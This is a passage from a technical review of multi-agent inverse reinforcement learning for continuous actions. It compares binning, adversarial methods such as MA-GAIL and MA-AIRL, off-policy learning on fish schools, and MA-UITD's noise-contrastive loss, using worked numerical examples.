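Both estimated weights are 6/7 of their true values, with $a \approx 0.86$ and $c \approx 2.57$. If the analyst knew the weights and estimated the noise level $\tau$ instead, the estimate would be 7/6 of the true value. Either way, the carriers appear to choose more randomly than they do. More data won't help, because the extra variance comes from the bins. Fitting a maximum-entropy model with one probability per bin won't help either if the model evaluates the reward only at the middle of each bin, because the extra variance again makes the best-fitting reward too flat.

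The distortion is worse for agents that act more precisely. A carrier whose weights add up to 8 has a variance of 0.0625, and the same bins shrink those weights by about a quarter. So if one carrier cares twice as much as another, the ratio appears to be 1.75 in the binned data. This matters in any study that compares individuals, because binning hides some of the difference between careful and careless agents.

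In this example the analyst can correct for the binning by subtracting $h^2/12$ from the measured variance, as statisticians have long done. This works because the policy is a Gaussian that is wide enough compared with the bins. For a policy with two peaks, or one that changes abruptly near an obstacle, the analyst would have to average the model's probability over each bin, which means computing integrals again. Over many time steps, binning also makes deterministic dynamics look random, because two actions in the same bin can lead to different next states.

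### Finer and adaptive bins

Halving the bin width to 0.25 cuts the loss in the carriers' weights from 14% to 4%, and halving it again cuts the loss to 1%. If shifts range over six units, a width of 0.125 gives 48 bins. That is manageable for two people and one sideways step, but 48 bins per joint would give the seven-jointed arm almost 600 billion actions.

With several agents, a finer grid of actions doesn't always bring the solution closer to that of the original game. Kroer and Sandholm (2015), in *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*, point to games in which the best equilibrium on a fine grid is easier to exploit in the original game than the worst equilibrium on a coarser one. A single agent does not have this problem, but in a game a finer grid also gives the opponents new options, which can shift the equilibrium.

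Kroer and Sandholm prove a bound for a broad class of games. In games without chance events, a player in an equilibrium of the binned game can gain at most twice the largest payoff error caused by rounding if they deviate in the original game. When payoffs change at a limited rate, narrower bins tighten this bound, and evenly spaced points are the best choice. However, the bound applies to Nash equilibria of games with known payoffs, and it limits the gain from deviating rather than the error in an inferred weight. In Günther and colleagues' two-player example, a million pairs of cost weights fitted the same behaviour, so a small gain from deviating does not imply a small error in the inferred weights.

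When payoffs change quickly in some places and slowly in others, an uneven grid makes better use of a limited number of bins. It could be fine near a possible collision and coarse elsewhere. But uneven bins distort the maximum-entropy model unless the analyst weights each bin by its width. Suppose a walker is indifferent between all headings and goes left half the time, and the grid has one wide bin on the left and three equal narrow ones on the right. The left bin then has probability 1/2 and each right bin 1/6. Without weights, the model can fit these probabilities only by giving the left bin a reward that is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ higher than that of each right bin, which wrongly implies that the walker prefers to go left.

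Correct weights may still not be enough when the agents are people. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked 80 people online to choose a path around an obstacle. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw three similar good paths on the right, and 41% of them went left. The maximum-entropy model predicted 23%, because it counts each similar path as a separate option. Bobu and colleagues propose a model that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours. It predicted 47.5%, which was not statistically significantly different from the observed share. The experiment was small, with 37 people in the second group, but it suggests that people's choices depend on how they group similar actions, which cannot be determined by choosing bin widths.

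Other methods keep the bins narrow but avoid listing every combination. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* (2019) gives each dimension its own set of probabilities and multiplies them to get the probability of a combined action. The seven-jointed arm then needs 77 probabilities instead of 19 million. In the maximum-entropy model, however, the probabilities multiply like this only if $Q$ is a sum of terms, one for each dimension. Such a sum cannot represent a walker who would pass quickly on the left or slowly on the right but dislikes the other two combinations.

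*Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL* (2017) avoids this restriction by having the agent choose one dimension at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. *Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning* (2024) narrows the range in stages. With three intervals at each of three levels, an agent compares only three options at a time but gets the precision of 27 bins.

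Both methods were designed for agents that know their reward and need a good action. Inferring a reward also requires the normaliser. For the first of several choices to have the right probability, its value must sum over every way of completing the action. When the arm picks an angle for its first joint, this sum covers all the settings of the other six joints, which is 1.8 million terms with 11 bins per joint. A neural network could estimate the sum, but the normaliser would then be approximate again, and the main reason for using bins was to compute it exactly.

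## Adversarial learning with new simulations at each update

Binning turns the normaliser's integral into a sum, but the number of terms soon becomes unmanageable. Adversarial methods avoid listing the actions by training a classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from behaviour that a learner produces in a simulator. They derive a reward from the classifier, train the learner on that reward, and repeat the cycle until the classifier does no better than chance.

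The two people carrying a table show how a classifier can contain a reward. Suppose half the shifts given to the classifier are recordings of person 1, with density $\pi_E(u)$, and half come from a learner with density $q(u)$. The best possible classifier gives a shift $u$ this probability of being a recording:

$$D(u) = \frac{\pi_E(u)}{\pi_E(u) + q(u)}.$$

The odds $D/(1-D)$ are therefore $\pi_E/q$. The learner is a program that outputs $q(u)$, so the analyst can multiply the odds by $q(u)$ to get $\pi_E(u)$ without computing an integral or using bins. The logarithm of $\pi_E(u)$ is $-4(u - 8/7)^2 + 0.12$. Under the maximum-entropy model, this is person 1's reward averaged over person 2's moves, apart from a constant.

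Over many time steps, this works only if the learner visits each state as often as the demonstrators do. If the recorded walkers are close together ten times as often as the learner's walkers, the odds are ten times too high for every action in those states. That adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to the apparent reward for being close. The error shrinks as the learner's behaviour approaches the demonstrators', which is why these methods keep running new simulations.

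### Imitation without a usable reward

*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) extended this idea to Markov games. In MA-GAIL, each agent has its own classifier, which takes the state and that agent's action as input. Each agent is trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions that its classifier classifies as the expert's. A variant with a shared classifier suits agents that cooperate fully, and a zero-sum variant suits agents that compete directly.

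In a task where three agents must cover three landmarks, the experts scored −13.5 and random agents −128.1. Trained on 400 demonstrations, MA-GAIL with separate classifiers scored −15.6 and behavioural cloning −25.8. Training each agent adversarially on its own, with behavioural clones in place of the others, gave −18.8.

MA-GAIL imitates well but doesn't recover a reward, because the classifier outputs one half for every action once the learner's density matches the experts'. This doesn't matter when only the behaviour is needed, as in *MAAIP* (2023), which adapts MA-GAIL to simulated fighters.

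### The equilibrium behind MA-AIRL

Yu and colleagues wanted the reward itself, so they needed a model of how rewards produce joint behaviour. Their Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MA-AIRL) uses what they call the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In a one-step game, each agent's action has this probability, given the others' actions $u_{-i}$:

$$P(u_i \mid u_{-i}) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda\, r_i(u_i, u_{-i})\big)}{\sum_{u_i'} \exp\big(\lambda\, r_i(u_i', u_{-i})\big)}.$$

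Here $\lambda$ is the inverse of the noise level $\tau$, and Yu and colleagues set it to 1. If the agents revise their intended actions in turn, each drawing a new one from this formula in response to the others' latest intentions, then after many rounds the joint action settles into a fixed distribution, which is the equilibrium. For games with many steps, the definition works backwards from the last step, with expected future reward in place of $r_i$.

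In a quantal response equilibrium, by contrast, an agent responds to the average of what the others might do. For the table carriers, whose shifts are continuous, the sum must be replaced with an integral. The new equilibrium then gives the same average shifts as before, but each person's variance is $2/7 \approx 0.29$ instead of 0.125, and the two people's shifts have a correlation of −0.75 instead of 0.

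The analyst can use that correlation to recover $a$ and $c$. Regressing person 1's shift on person 2's gives a slope of $-c/(a+c) = -0.75$ and a leftover variance of $1/(2(a+c)) = 1/8$, so $a = 1$ and $c = 3$. The analyst can also use the intercept of 0.5 to find person 1's target, which the analyst previously had to know. But this works only if the equilibrium assumption is right. If the carriers really respond only to each other's average behaviour, their shifts are uncorrelated and the same regression gives $c = 0$, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that they don't care about keeping the table straight.

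### Why pseudolikelihood replaces the likelihood

Fitting the rewards by maximum likelihood requires the probability of each recorded joint action. The settled distribution rarely has a formula for this probability, although the carriers' quadratic rewards give one. Yu and colleagues instead use a pseudolikelihood, the product of the agents' conditional probabilities, which for the carriers is $P(u_1 \mid u_2)\,P(u_2 \mid u_1)$. Each factor needs a normaliser over only one agent's actions.

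They prove that the estimate that maximises the pseudolikelihood approaches the maximum-likelihood estimate as the number of demonstrations grows, assuming that the experts follow a unique equilibrium of this kind. The theorem gives no error bound for a few hundred demonstrations.

The conditional probabilities can also contradict one another. Suppose agent 1 tends to match agent 2's choice while agent 2 tends to avoid a match. The first habit implies a positive correlation and the second a negative one, so no joint distribution has both. The rounds of revision still converge, but to a distribution whose conditional probabilities differ from the model's. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this mismatch is small when the conditionals come from a large dataset. The problem does not arise when the agents share one reward.

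### How MA-AIRL turns the fit into a classifier

Over a whole trajectory, each agent's normaliser is still an integral that nobody can compute exactly. MA-AIRL estimates it by importance sampling, which draws actions from a convenient density $q$ and corrects for having used the wrong one. For a single action and a candidate reward $f$,

$$\int \exp f(u)\,du = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim q}\left[\frac{\exp f(u)}{q(u)}\right].$$

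The estimate is good only if $q$ lies close to the behaviour that $f$ implies. For person 1, a sampler with the right spread but a mean 0.25 too high needs about 65 draws to bring the standard error down to 10%. If the mean is a full unit too high, it needs about 298,000. The sampler therefore has to follow the reward as it changes, and MA-AIRL uses the learner's own policy $q_i$ for this. The classifier for agent $i$ has the policy built into it:

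$$D_i = \frac{\exp f_i}{\exp f_i + q_i(u_i \mid s)}.$$

When the learner matches the experts, $D_i$ still ends up at one half. But that now requires $\exp f_i = q_i$, so $f_i$ retains the log-probability of the experts' actions. During training, the learner's reward is

$$\log D_i - \log(1 - D_i) = f_i - \log q_i(u_i \mid s),$$

whose last term is the entropy bonus from the maximum-entropy model.

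The function $f_i$ is not quite the reward, because the log-probability of an action equals $Q - V$ when the noise level is 1, and both terms include the future. MA-AIRL splits it into two neural networks:

$$f_i = g_i(s, u_i) + \gamma\, h_i(s') - h_i(s).$$

Over an episode, the $h_i$ terms cancel except at the start and the end. Without discounting, a reward of 1 for entering a narrow part of the corridor and a penalty of 1 for leaving it cancel out for anyone who walks through, so we cannot tell from recordings whether they exist. Yu and colleagues include $h_i$ to absorb such terms and take $g_i$ as the recovered reward.

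Each round of training then has three steps:

1. The current policies play the game in the simulator.
2. The classifiers train on these trajectories and on samples from the demonstrations.
3. The policies train on the reward from the updated classifiers.

For the last step, Yu and colleagues use Song and colleagues' multi-agent version of ACKTR, a policy-gradient method. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if it did better than expected. In this version, the network that estimates the expected result also receives the other agents' actions, but only during training. Each policy receives only its own agent's observation. ACKTR also approximates the curvature of the objective to choose better updates. Before the first round, behavioural cloning provides rough initial policies.

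In an important departure from the theory, each policy in the working algorithm draws its action independently of the others, given the state, and each classifier in the tests receives only its own agent's action. Such a classifier cannot use the correlation that revealed the carriers' weights and targets. If the carriers followed the theoretical equilibrium, a classifier for person 1 alone would fit a variance of 2/7 and give an estimate of $a + c = 1.75$ instead of 4.

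### Tests with discrete actions

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on three simulated tasks with 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The first was the task with three agents and three landmarks. In the second, a speaker that cannot move directs a listener to a landmark, and in the third, an adversary tries to keep an agent away from its target. They compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL on imitation and on how well the learned rewards correlated with the true ones. MA-AIRL's rewards correlated more strongly.

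Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, ran the same three tasks and could not reproduce these correlations, which they suggest may be due to differences between the two implementations. In their tests, rewards with a low correlation could still train agents to behave like the experts, so the failure to reproduce the correlations does not show that MA-AIRL's rewards were useless.

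None of the three tasks appears to have had continuous actions. Yu and colleagues released their code with OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment*, whose documentation describes "a continuous observation and discrete action space". In the maintained successor, PettingZoo, the landmark task *Simple Spread* lets agents stay still or move in one of four directions by default, with continuous actions as an option. Wälchli and colleagues list MA-AIRL among three precedents for combining several agents with continuous actions, but it is a precedent more for its mathematics than for its experiments.

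### What sampling makes possible

The method carries over to continuous actions with little change. A policy network can output the mean and spread of a Gaussian. Drawing an action from that Gaussian and calculating its density takes very little computation. For the seven-jointed arm, the network outputs 14 numbers, a mean and a spread for each joint, instead of the 19 million probabilities needed with 11 bins per joint.

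The analyst must be able to run the simulator but doesn't need equations for the dynamics. The reward can be any function a neural network can represent, and it needn't be smooth in the actions, because a policy-gradient method uses only the reward's values.

A simulator also lets the learner adapt to new conditions. Song and colleagues recorded two-legged walkers carrying a long plank over flat ground, then made the ground bumpy and the weights lighter, so the recorded behaviour was too forceful. With ten demonstrations, agents trained by behavioural cloning failed 39.8% of the time, while MA-GAIL's agents, which could practise on the new ground, failed 26.2%.

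However, a single Gaussian has only one peak, so it cannot represent the two-peaked policy of the walker in the corridor who wants to pass on either side. It either covers only one side or spreads across the middle, where the collision happens. A more flexible policy network can avoid this, but its density must remain easy to compute because the classifier uses it.

### The price of fresh simulations

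According to *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies* (2020), inverse reinforcement learning is less efficient than behavioural cloning because it has to solve a reinforcement-learning problem inside its learning loop. MA-AIRL avoids some of this work by improving the policies a little in each round instead of solving the whole problem. But an on-policy optimiser cannot reuse trajectories from earlier rounds, so every round needs new ones.

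Jeon and colleagues trained on the three small tasks for 50,000 episodes of 25 steps, or 1.25 million simulated steps. Their largest set of demonstrations had 200 episodes, so the learner needed 250 times as many steps as the experts provided. Running that many steps is practical for dots moving on a plane, but not for a detailed simulation of fluid around swimming fish, and an experimenter who has only a film of real animals cannot simulate new steps at all.

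The agents also learn at the same time, so each one trains against partners whose behaviour is changing. Suppose three people share a load, and person $i$ shifts by $u_i$ and receives the reward $-u_i^2 - 3(u_1+u_2+u_3)^2$. The best outcome is for everyone to stay still. If all three start by shifting 0.1 and each then switches to the best response to the other two, they shift by −0.15, then 0.225, then −0.34, and so on, further from the solution each time. If each person instead moves only halfway to the best response, the shifts shrink towards zero. However, smaller adjustments take more rounds, and each round needs new simulations. In MA-AIRL, the rewards also change during training.

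Policies can imitate experts well even when the learned reward is bad. In Jeon and colleagues' tests on the landmark task with 200 demonstrations, MA-AIRL's policies scored −78.4, close to the experts' −77.1, when the classifiers received every agent's observations. Jeon and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch on the rewards from those classifiers. The new agents scored −208.9, worse than random agents at −178.6. The rewards had worked for the original learners but not for agents with a different starting point. When each classifier received only one agent's observations and actions, the new agents scored −70.6, slightly better than the experts.

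Jeon and colleagues suspect that MA-AIRL's rewards overfit to the latest simulations. Their experts also took the most probable action every time, which contradicts the maximum-entropy model and may have made the rewards harder to recover.

### Reusing simulations

Jeon and colleagues' own method, MA-DAAC, stores simulated steps and reuses them to train both the classifiers and the policies. It doesn't correct for older steps having come from different policies. They tested it on a task with discrete actions in which half the agents are rovers and half are towers that tell the rovers where to go. The table shows the scores after 100,000 training episodes with 50 demonstrations. "New agents" means agents trained from scratch on the learned reward.

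| Agents | Experts | MA-AIRL, imitation | MA-DAAC, imitation | MA-AIRL, new agents | MA-DAAC, new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 127.5 | 98.3 | 123.6 | 73.6 | 102.5 |
| 12 | 126.3 | 70.9 | 106.2 | 66.7 | 86.1 |
| 16 | 123.9 | 47.5 | 82.2 | 53.8 | 77.3 |

MA-DAAC also differs from MA-AIRL in estimating values with a network that all agents share and that learns which other agents to attend to, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reuse. The gap in imitation narrows with more demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations and 16 agents, MA-AIRL scored 108.5 and MA-DAAC 113.1. On the three small tasks, the final imitation scores were similar, and MA-DAAC's main advantage was speed.

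### Sharing one policy among identical animals

If all the agents are alike, they can share one policy and one classifier. *Swarm Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Biological Systems* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2021; a different group from the one that developed MA-AIRL) calls this approach PS-AIRL. An episode with 20 animals gives the shared networks 20 trajectories to learn from, and the number of networks doesn't grow with the group.

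Their agents choose a forward speed and a turning rate, so the actions are continuous. In one task, the agents must gather in one place. In the other, they imitate the Vicsek model, a physics simulation in which each particle turns towards the average heading of its neighbours. The table gives the results with 150 demonstrations, and higher scores are better in both tasks.

| Task | Agents | Experts | PS-AIRL | Behavioural cloning |
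|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | 5 | −38.9 | −52.3 | −67.9 |
| Gathering | 20 | −52.8 | −62.8 | −88.7 |
| Vicsek model | 5 | 295.3 | 267.3 | 206.5 |
| Vicsek model | 20 | 288.4 | 262.8 | 243.6 |

PS-AIRL's distance from the experts hardly depends on the size of the group, which supports parameter sharing. But Yu, Wu and colleagues compare it only with behavioural cloning and random agents, so they do not measure how many simulations sharing saves over separate networks. The evidence for the reward consists of plots for single moments. In one, an agent heading away from the group gets a higher reward for turning. This makes sense for gathering, but it is a weak test of the reward.

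Sharing a reward function also rules out some of the differences between fish that a biologist might want to find. If two fish have different preferences in the same situation, the shared function averages those preferences unless the observations distinguish the fish.

### Using symmetry to stretch the demonstrations

*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with PS-AIRL, reduces the number of demonstrations needed instead. If a recorded group of robots had been facing north instead of east, each robot's acceleration would have turned by the same 90 degrees, so rotating the whole recording, including the actions, gives another plausible recording. With four rotations and four reflections, each demonstration becomes eight. The classifier trains on transformed versions of both the demonstrations and the learner's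 behaviour.

They added this to MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL on three tasks with continuous actions. On a gathering task with 300 demonstrations, MA-AIRL with symmetry scored between −29.5 and −23.1 for groups of 5 to 20 agents, while plain MA-AIRL scored −47.4 and −44.9 at two of these sizes. They also ran the policies on real wheeled robots and measured the total distance, where less is better. Adding symmetry reduced this distance from 668.6 to 580.8 when five robots gathered, and from 1,237.7 to 1,023.8 when four robots chased a fifth. They report one figure per method for each task, with no measure of how much the results varied.

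Tian, Qi and colleagues also prove that symmetry never raises an upper bound on the error in the recovered reward. Lowering this bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error in any given case. The proof assumes that all agents share one reward, so it doesn't cover agents with conflicting goals.

The method needs fewer recordings, but it doesn't save simulator time because it still simulates new behaviour in every round. It can also mislead the classifier if the behaviour isn't symmetric. For example, if everyone in the corridor keeps right by convention, reflecting the recordings adds an equal number in which everyone keeps left, so the training data no longer show a preference for either side.

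## Learning from stored data: off-policy and offline methods

Off-policy methods reduce the need for new simulations by reusing behaviour from earlier policies, while offline methods learn only from the recordings. For several agents with continuous actions, the main examples are Wälchli and colleagues' fish-school algorithm (2023) and Zhang and colleagues' MA-UITD (October 2026).

### Estimating the normaliser from old trajectories

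The fish-school algorithm infers its reward by guided cost learning. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, developed this method for single robots with unknown dynamics. A neural network with weights $\theta$ represents the reward, and $R_\theta(\xi)$ is the total reward of a trajectory $\xi$. Under the maximum-entropy model, the log-likelihood of $K$ demonstrations is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_\theta(\xi_k) - K \log Z_\theta, \qquad Z_\theta = \int \exp R_\theta(\xi)\,d\xi.$$

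The first term is easy to compute. The second is an integral over every possible trajectory, which guided cost learning estimates by importance sampling. It draws its samples from a policy that it keeps training on the current reward. MA-AIRL, the adversarial method of Yu and colleagues, does the same.

Unlike MA-AIRL, it also keeps the older trajectories, so it has to correct for their having come from different policies. With $M$ stored trajectories, the estimate is

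$$Z_\theta \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\exp R_\theta(\xi_m)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m'=1}^{M} p_{m'}(\xi_m)},$$

where $p_{m'}(\xi_m)$ is the density of trajectory $m$ under the policy that produced trajectory $m'$.

The table-carrying example shows why the denominator averages over policies. Suppose half of Person 1's stored shifts come from a policy whose mean is 0.25 too high, and half from an older policy whose mean is 1 too high. If the analyst divides each term by the density of the policy that produced that shift, the older half adds so much variance that a standard error of 10% requires about 149,000 shifts. Dividing by the average of the two densities requires at most 230, because this average is never less than half the better policy's density.

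Long trajectories remain a problem even with averaging. If one policy gives every action in a trajectory a density 1% higher than another policy does, the trajectory's density is about 21,000 times as high after 1,000 steps, the length of the fish trajectories. A few stored trajectories can then dominate the estimate.

The samples used to estimate the normaliser also have to include the demonstrations. Otherwise the reward network can keep raising the reward of the demonstrations without raising the estimate, and the likelihood appears to grow without limit. Finn and colleagues report that this happened frequently with small batches. Weighting the demonstrations as samples requires the density of the demonstrators' policy, which is unknown and has to be approximated. Wälchli and colleagues fit a linear controller with Gaussian noise to the recordings, which is a crude model of a fish that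 reacts differently to near and distant neighbours.

### Choosing which stored steps to reuse

The policy also learns from old simulations, and here the algorithm uses a technique called ReF-ER. Novati and Koumoutsakos (2018), in *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay*, designed it for costly physics simulations, among other uses. For each stored action, it computes the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(u \mid s)}{\mu(u \mid s)},$$

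where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\mu$ is the policy that took the action. If $\rho$ is greater than a limit $c$ or less than $1/c$, the policy update ignores the action. A penalty also pulls the current policy towards the stored behaviour, and it strengthens when more than 10% of the stored steps fall outside the limits. With the default settings, $c$ starts at 5 and falls to about 2.1 after five million steps.

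Suppose person 1's stored shifts come from a policy with a mean of 0.5, and the current policy has a mean of 1.14. A stored shift of 0.8 is nearly as likely under the current policy as under the old one, with $\rho \approx 0.9$, so the update uses it. A shift of 0.5 has $\rho \approx 0.19$, just below the lower limit of 0.2, so the update ignores it. Because the test applies to single steps, the ratios don't compound as they do over whole trajectories.

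The complete algorithm of Wälchli and colleagues repeats these steps:

1. The current policy acts in the simulator. The program stores each step in a memory of 262,144 steps and each trajectory in a separate batch.
2. After each new step, the policy trains on 128 stored steps. The program first recalculates their rewards, since the reward network may have changed since it stored them.
3. After every 10,000 new steps, the reward network trains on 16 demonstrations and 16 stored trajectories.

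The reward changes much less often than the policy so that the policy has time to adapt.

### From single robots to schools of fish

Wälchli and colleagues first tested the algorithm on three simulated robots, each acting alone. They trained an expert for ten million steps, recorded 100 of its trajectories, and inferred a reward and a policy using five million new steps. The policy earned 95% of the expert's return for a swimmer with two action dimensions and a hopper with three, and 65% for a two-legged walker with six.

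They attribute the lower score to the walker's larger state and action spaces. The learned reward is also a problem. The network's output lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so an episode of 1,000 steps can earn at most 500. The walker's policy already earned this maximum, so training it longer on the same reward could not have closed the gap.

The multi-agent test used 25 simulated fish swimming at constant speed in three dimensions. In the model that produced the demonstrations, fish move away from neighbours that are too close. Otherwise they align with those at a medium distance and approach those further away. Wälchli and colleagues tuned these distances to make the fish mill, or circle a common centre. They kept 50 trajectories with an average rotation above 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1.

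Each fish observed 35 numbers describing its seven nearest neighbours and could turn by up to 4 degrees per step. The learned policy reached a rotation of about 0.8 after roughly a million steps. It also reproduced two variants of milling from the demonstrations, one in place and one with a sideways drift.

Wälchli and colleagues examined the learned reward by rotating each fish's heading and recalculating the reward. Heading made little difference at the start, when the fish were in random positions. Once they were milling, the reward was highest at their actual headings. This shows that the network had learned to recognise milling, but it doesn't reveal what a fish wants. The fish followed movement rules, so there was no true reward to compare with the learned one.

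The study also does not show how many simulations the algorithm saves, because it includes no on-policy method for comparison. Wälchli and colleagues describe their algorithm as, to the best of their knowledge, the first off-policy one for several agents with continuous states and actions. Jeon and colleagues had already reused simulations in 2020, but they tested their method on discrete actions. Wälchli and colleagues warn that success depends heavily on the algorithm's settings, and their search for good ones took 144 runs of up to 24 hours each on a 12-core processor.

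*Inverse reinforcement learning for objective discovery in collective behavior of artificial swimmers* (2025) replaced the simple movement rules with fluid dynamics, using the Navier–Stokes equations to simulate four swimmers in a two-dimensional viscous flow. A policy trained to swim efficiently produced the demonstrations, so their objective was known, unlike that of the fish school. The study inferred rewards for individuals and for the group, then interpreted them with sensitivity analysis and symbolic regression, which looks for a short formula that reproduces a network's output. The abstract describes the methods as readily applicable to data from natural swimmers, but the demonstrations were synthetic.

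Wälchli and colleagues' algorithm still needs a simulator throughout training, and errors in a simulator of real fish could distort the inferred reward.

### Successor features and beliefs about others

Offline methods avoid this requirement. For single agents, they have a long history in economics, where researchers infer preferences from fixed records of people's choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the economists' standard model is equivalent to the maximum-entropy model. Kang also notes that some classical methods work poorly with many dimensions and others need an estimate of the dynamics.

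MA-UITD, short for Multi-Agent Unilateral Inverse Temporal Difference Learning, extends a single-agent offline method to Markov games. Zhang and colleagues assume that agent $i$'s reward depends only on the state it arrives in:

$$r_i(s') = \Phi(s')^\top w_i.$$

A neural network $\Phi$ maps the state to a list of features. All agents share these features, but each has its own reward weights $w_i$. For each action $u_i$, a second network estimates the belief-conditioned successor features $\bar\psi_i(s,u_i)$. These are the discounted total of each feature that agent $i$ expects after taking $u_i$, averaged over its beliefs about the other agents' actions. The expected future reward is $\bar\psi_i(s,u_i)^\top w_i$.

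The game *Gems* illustrates the benefit of this separation. Suppose one feature equals 1 when both agents reach the purple gem together, and its weight is 6 for each agent. Red is one step away, and Blue arrives at the same moment half the time, whatever Red does. Ignoring later chances, the successor feature for stepping onto the gem is 0.5, so the step is worth 3. If Blue stops coming, the successor feature and the value of the step both fall to zero, but the weight is still 6. By contrast, the averaged reward implied by MAMQL's critic would fall from 3 to zero.

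The policy is

$$\pi_i(u_i \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\bar\psi_i(s,u_i)^\top w_i/\tau\big)}{\int \exp\big(\bar\psi_i(s,u_i')^\top w_i/\tau\big)\,du_i'}.$$

This policy resembles the maximum-entropy policy, but its values don't include a bonus for randomness. For an agent choosing among three headings worth 1, 0 and 0 at unit noise, the soft value, with the bonus, is 1.55. Here the value is 0.58, the average reward the agent will receive. The experts in the continuous tests learned with multi-agent soft actor-critic, which includes the bonus, so the model doesn't match them exactly.

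### The temporal-difference loss

The successor features satisfy a recursion like the Bellman equation: the total from now on equals the features of the next state plus the discounted total from there. MA-UITD enforces this by minimising a temporal-difference loss over recorded transitions,

$$L_i^{\text{TD}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\bar\psi_i(s_t,u_{i,t}) - \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma\,\tilde\psi_i(s_{t+1},u_{i,t+1})\big\|^2\Big],$$

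where $\tilde\psi_i$ is a slowly updated copy of the network that the calculation treats as fixed.

The method needs no model of the dynamics or of the other agents' policies, because it uses the recorded next state and the other agents' recorded actions instead. It also uses the agent's own recorded next action instead of searching for the best way to continue. Zhang and colleagues thus assume that each agent correctly predicts how the others behave on average.

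The averaging is correct only if the agents' recorded actions are independent of each other in a given state. The *Gems* recordings may violate this condition, because they mix equal shares of fully cooperative and fully competitive play, and the positions early in an episode may not yet show which kind it is. If Red heads for the purple gem only in cooperative episodes, then whenever Red does so, Blue nearly always does too. The loss would then assign Red's move a value close to 6, as if Red's choice caused Blue to come. If Red switched to this move and Blue's behavior stayed the same, the move would be worth only about 3.

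This loss alone cannot determine the reward, because setting every feature to zero would minimize it. A second loss has to connect the values to the agents' choices.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Fitting the policy by maximum likelihood would require the integral in its denominator. Noise-contrastive estimation replaces this calculation with a recognition task, in which the model has to pick out the recorded action from a set that also contains $K$ sampled alternatives. Let $q^+ = \bar\psi_i(s,u_i)^\top w_i$ be the score of the recorded action and $q_k^-$ the score of alternative $k$. The loss is

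$$L_i^{\text{NCE}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp(q^+/\tau)}{\exp(q^+/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(q_k^-/\tau)}\right].$$

For example, suppose person 1 shifts by 1.1, and the alternatives, drawn uniformly between −3 and 3, are −0.5, 0.4 and 2.0. Each model calculates the probability of the recorded shift from the scores of these four shifts, without an integral. A model with the correct reward gives 0.86 and a model that treats person 1 as indifferent gives 0.25, so the correct reward has the lower loss.

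This comparison has a sound theoretical basis. In *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, Ma and Collins (2018) studied the same kind of loss for finite sets of options and proved that the estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows, even with one alternative per observation. However, their loss subtracts the log-probability of drawing each option as an alternative from that option's score.

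The loss of Zhang and colleagues doesn't subtract this term. That would be harmless if they drew the alternatives uniformly, because the term would be the same for every action. But according to their appendix, they take each alternative from the agent's own recorded actions at randomly chosen moments. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) shows what a loss of this form then learns. The best score is not the log-probability of the action in the current state, but the logarithm of

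$$\frac{\pi_i(u_i \mid s)}{\zeta_i(u_i)},$$

apart from a constant, where $\zeta_i$ is the distribution of the agent's actions over all states.

The table-carrying example has only one state, so the recorded shifts and the alternatives come from the same distribution. The ratio is 1 for every shift, and the loss is lowest when person 1 appears indifferent.

The error is smaller with many states. Suppose person 1's mean shift varies between states with the same variance as the noise, 0.125, and both are Gaussian. The fitted score then has half the correct curvature, and its peak is twice as far from the overall average shift as it should be. If the means vary with ten times the variance of the noise, the curvature is only about 9% too low and the peak about 10% too far from the average. The temporal-difference loss may reduce these errors further, since the scores must also be consistent with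 rewards for the states that follow. The errors should be largest for agents that behave similarly in every state.

Adding the missing term would correct this without changing how the alternatives are drawn. Drawing them uniformly would also work, but becomes inefficient with many action dimensions. If plausible values cover a fifth of each joint's range, a uniform draw for the seven-jointed arm is plausible in all seven joints only once in 78,125 draws. The model would learn little from rejecting the rest. The most efficient distribution for drawing alternatives is not obvious. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) found that, for a related loss, even the data's own distribution isn't optimal.

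The type of loss used in noise-contrastive estimation learns a ratio only up to a constant factor, as *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out. In MA-UITD this factor can differ from state to state, so the loss compares actions within a state but can't determine which states are better. The temporal-difference loss has to link the states.

The integral comes up again when the learned agents have to act. Zhang and colleagues score 256 candidate actions spread evenly over the allowed range and draw one according to the scores. This is equivalent to 16 values per dimension for two action dimensions, but it would be just over two per joint for the seven-jointed arm.

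### Discrete tests against two rivals

Zhang and colleagues compared MA-UITD with MAMQL and MA-AIRL on three two-agent games with discrete actions. In *Simple Spread*, the agents must cover two landmarks. In *Simple Push*, a "good" agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary tries to push it away. The third game is *Gems*. The table gives average returns (higher is better) over three training runs of each method, with 500 test episodes per run.

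| Method | *Simple Spread* | *Simple Push*, adversary | *Simple Push*, good agent | *Gems* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
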